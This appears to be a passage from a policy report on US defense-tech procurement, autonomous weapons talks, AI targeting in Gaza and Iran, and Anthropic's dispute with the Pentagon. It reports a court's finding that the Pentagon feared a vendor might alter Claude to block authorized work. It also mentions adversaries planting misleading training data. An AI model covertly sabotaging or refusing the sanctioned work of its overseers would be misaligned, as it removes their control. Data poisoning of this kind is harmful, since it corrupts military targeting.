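There is no evidence that any of these people changed a company's rank, and some evidence suggests they did not. SpaceX, Databricks and Anduril had raised the most money of the companies on the 2023 list, so a ranking based largely on capital raised would have put them near the top whoever designed it. SVDG can also say that it used the same formula for three years, relied on public data, stated the ranking's limits and named its partners.

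These are reasonable defenses, but outsiders cannot check the most important one. As Pickard notes, SVDG does not publish the weights in its formula, so nobody else can recalculate the scores. Even if nobody cheats, the formula also favors the kind of investment the partners make. When a fund like Franklin's buys new shares in a company, the purchase adds to the capital the company has raised, which increases its score.

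SVDG's policy advice sometimes helps the companies it ranks more directly. In 2023 it criticized the government for giving a munitions award to an "underperforming incumbent" and named Ursa Major and X-Bow, both on its list, as the kind of supplier the country needed. The advice may have been right, but a reader would want to know which companies the group's partners and board members own, and SVDG could print that beside each company on the list.

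### Other Transaction agreements

The spread of Other Transaction agreements is the rule change that best tests the critics' fears. The Pentagon makes these contracts outside the standard federal purchasing rules. NASA first used them in the 1950s. They are exempt from the laws that require competition and govern contract disputes, and the two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data and the intellectual property.

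For decades these agreements paid mainly for research and prototypes. Then the defense policy act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without another competition. Lauren Dailey, a purchasing specialist at the Defense Innovation Unit, noticed the clause, and the unit built its method around it. Officials describe a problem, companies pitch solutions in short papers and demonstrations, and the winner can then get a long-term deal. A startup avoids months of special accounting, and its rivals have fewer ways to delay the award by protesting.

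The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. But most of the money still does not go to production. Follow-on production awards were worth $2.2 billion in 2024, about 12% of the total.

The Silicon Valley Defense Group wants lawmakers to "institutionalize and scale" contracts made outside the standard rules, which it says are demonstrably speeding up delivery. Its evidence is that the use of these contracts grew along with total awards to the ranked companies. But they made up only about 12% of federal awards to those companies in fiscal 2024, excluding SpaceX. If total awards rose 2.3-fold, as Pentagon spending on the full list did, these contracts could explain at most about a fifth of the increase.

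Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged these agreements in some cases but also called them a perfect way to make sweetheart deals. He warned that a badly written one can make it very hard to hold a company to its promises. Haste may also be reducing competition more widely. Bloomberg Government found more than 7,000 suppliers that received at least 90% of their money from a military service without competition in fiscal 2025. Spending on them rose 57% to $97 billion, an increase Bloomberg Government links to the push for faster buying. Many of these suppliers presumably have nothing to do with defense tech, so the findings are a warning about fast buying in general.

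Nobody can say how often Other Transaction agreements go wrong, because the Pentagon has not tracked them properly. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had, what they were worth or which had moved from prototype to production. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the data were still poor. Congress receives a yearly list that the public cannot see.

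These findings mean that SVDG cannot know that the agreements work as well as it claims, although they do not show that the agreements waste money. It would be sensible to fix the records before expanding the use of the agreements much further. SVDG itself asked for part of this in 2023, when it recommended tracking which companies receive the Defense Innovation Unit's Other Transaction agreements, but its seven recommendations in 2025 did not repeat the request.

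## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting and who sets the limits

Some critics would object to the military's AI purchases even if every contract were fair and well documented. Arms-control and humanitarian groups, such as Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, mostly argue that a machine should not decide whom to kill. AI-safety researchers are more likely to argue that today's models make too many mistakes for this kind of work.

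These are different objections, and better engineering could satisfy the safety researchers without satisfying Human Rights Watch. A drone that recognized soldiers more reliably than any human pilot would still have no understanding of the life it was ending. The Red Cross takes a position between the two. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would still allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

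### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, which made the review conference that November the obvious place to start them.

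In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The United States largely preferred to let each country set its own controls under existing humanitarian law. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

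The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date.

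Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames both countries. But in Løvold's account, Russia refused the final wording, while the United States had helped weaken earlier drafts. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The more pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, since Russia and the United States can each still veto anything binding.

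Treaty supporters may now leave the convention and write their own agreement, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 after consensus talks disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, yet production and trade in landmines fell sharply. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure, and it would be harder to verify than a landmine ban because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.

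### Whether the models are reliable enough

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has made one of the fullest cases against using commercial AI models in targeting. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers worried too much about whether chatbots might help someone build a biological weapon, and too little about militaries that were already using similar models for surveillance and targeting. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, where an enemy can plant misleading material that the developers may never find.

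In a 2025 paper on weakened safety thresholds, Khlaaf and West examined the effects of military demand. Before a nuclear power system is switched on, engineers agree on how often it may fail. AI companies largely choose their own thresholds, and talk of a race with China gives them a reason to choose loose ones. The need to repay investors quickly, which worries critics of the defense boom, gives companies another reason to do so.

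Models have improved greatly since 2024, so error rates from that time are a poor guide to today's systems. Khlaaf's argument about tampering remains more relevant. A model that is excellent at mathematics can still fail when an enemy paints a truck in an odd pattern, and only tests in realistic conditions would reveal this. Such tests may exist, but few results are public, so it is hard for anyone outside the military to judge how reliable the current systems are.

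### Precision and "appropriate" human judgment

Defense-tech companies and officials answer that AI can make war less indiscriminate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, often contrasts smart weapons with landmines, which cannot tell a school bus from a tank. Officials also argue that autonomous weapons help deter China, and that rivals are building them anyway.

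Luckey has a point about some weapons. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, a drone that can still recognize a tank may be safer for bystanders than one that falls wherever it loses contact. But total harm also depends on the number of strikes. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

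The other common reply is that Pentagon policy already requires human judgment. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that weapons go through realistic testing.

This rule is weaker than many people assume, because it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who released a group of drones after choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit might well have exercised "appropriate" judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

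Certain autonomous weapons need approval from a panel of senior officials, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon once said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had qualified for review or that every one that did had received a waiver. Congress has since addressed notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

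Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. Soon after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He feared that a rapid revision would shorten testing (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026).

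The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and says that AI systems must be reliable and controllable. The Pentagon's budget request for this year is more worrying. Liang reports that it would cut funding for the department's independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it. It is hard to see how the testing office, with a third of its funding, could keep up with a new command devoted to fielding these weapons.

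### What happened in Gaza and Iran

The best-known wartime evidence is about AI-enabled targeting, in which people still approve the strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender. Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

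The officers said the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, but they were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the software.

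People, not software, made some of the decisions the officers described. By their account, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and it often bombed people in their homes. The New York Times later reported separately that Israel had loosened its rules on civilian casualties at the start of the war. Strikes under these rules could have killed a great many people even if analysts had compiled the target list by hand. Lavender probably made the list much longer, but how many deaths that added is unknown.

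There is less public evidence about the 2026 war with Iran. American forces said they struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though planners had presumably chosen many of them in advance. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, the military's targeting system, had used Anthropic's model Claude to help propose targets, rank them by importance and supply their coordinates. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that his forces used AI tools but said that people always made the final decisions about what to strike. The military has not published how long those people took to decide or how often they rejected a suggestion.

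On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. According to the New York Times, a preliminary American inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that planners had relied on outdated intelligence that identified the school as part of a neighboring naval base.

Many people suspected that AI had chosen the school, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. If the intelligence was out of date, a human analyst working from the same file could have made the same mistake. AI could still have left people less time to notice the mistake. To find out, investigators would need records of what the software suggested and what each person checked.

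Neither case would necessarily fall under a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a person approved the strikes. Campaigners know this, and Stop Killer Robots now also warns about AI "in the targeting cycle". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the rules closer to how armies currently use AI, but it would also complicate a treaty, because governments have not even agreed how to define autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.

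### Anthropic's refusal

The war began a day after the Pentagon had turned against Anthropic, whose model it was using. Anthropic had signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 and had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers, but it kept its prohibitions on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from a court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarizes.

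Unlike the campaigners, Amodei wrote in his public statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, though he said current AI was not reliable enough for them. Anthropic therefore shared the engineers' objection to such weapons, which was about reliability, and objected on principle only to surveillance. It did not object to the kind of targeting work Claude was doing in Maven.

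On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, a step usually associated with foreign suppliers. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics replied that these limits mostly repeated existing law and policy, which the government could change. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later.

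Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to set the same limits as Anthropic, and former senior military officials supported Anthropic in court. The Pentagon went ahead, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By May, despite the new protest at Google, other large AI companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the terms Anthropic had refused.

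Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

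Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. The court decided only that the Pentagon had enough reason under one law to exclude a supplier. It did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or rule on whether AI should control weapons.

If the Pentagon feared that Claude was a serious security risk, it was odd to keep using it to select targets during the war. An official could reply that this showed the problem, because the military had become so dependent on one company that it could not remove the product at the start of a war. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

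### The seller, the Pentagon or Congress

The lawsuits reflect a disagreement about who should set the limits. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, and a company can ordinarily decline to sell something for a use it considers unsafe. But voters did not choose Amodei, and few people would want a company to switch off a military system during a battle because it disliked the order.

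A company that states its terms before signing is very different, though, from one that can interfere afterward. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on, which seems sensible for any weapon. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, read this as applying to companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. If they are right, a company that openly refused one use in every contract could lose its government business even if it never interfered with a system after delivery.

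The Pentagon bases its claim to decide on the chain of command, which runs up to an elected president. The weakness in this claim is that no American law generally bans autonomous weapons, so the main specific limit is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" in practice accepts whatever the Pentagon's policy becomes, within the laws of war. Definitions are also a problem. Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" could cover more than the directive's "autonomous weapon system", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's own definitions need updating.

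Congress has the best claim to set lasting limits, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defense policy bill. According to Liang, the rules would require that operators be able to supervise and stop these weapons, that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. The rules would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

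The Republican majority accepted this text, which came largely from two Democrats, in a draft that also urges the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of the technology. So at least some people in Washington agree that limits and rapid adoption can go together. The record-keeping rule is especially useful because it would help investigators answer the open question about Minab, if Congress applied it to targeting software as well as weapons.

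The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. Until Congress finishes the legislation, the Pentagon sets most of the limits on its own use of AI, and suppliers that object risk losing its business.

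### Where SVDG stands

The Silicon Valley Defense Group seems to have taken no public side in the Anthropic dispute or the treaty debate. Its 2025 report promoted cheap autonomous systems without proposing rules on human control or testing, but that doesn't necessarily mean the group opposes limits. It mostly works on purchasing and finance, and because it brings together AI companies, investors and Pentagon officials, it has an obvious reason to stay out of a fight between them.

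Khlaaf could agree with some of what the group has published, such as the cautious advice from the 2021 forum and the 2025 warning about the loss of technical evaluators.

SVDG's proposed adoption scorecards for purchasing offices are more of a problem. If the scores counted only what an office had fielded, an office that held back a drone because it kept misidentifying trucks would look worse than one that fielded it anyway. SVDG could fix this by asking that the scorecards also include test results and failures.
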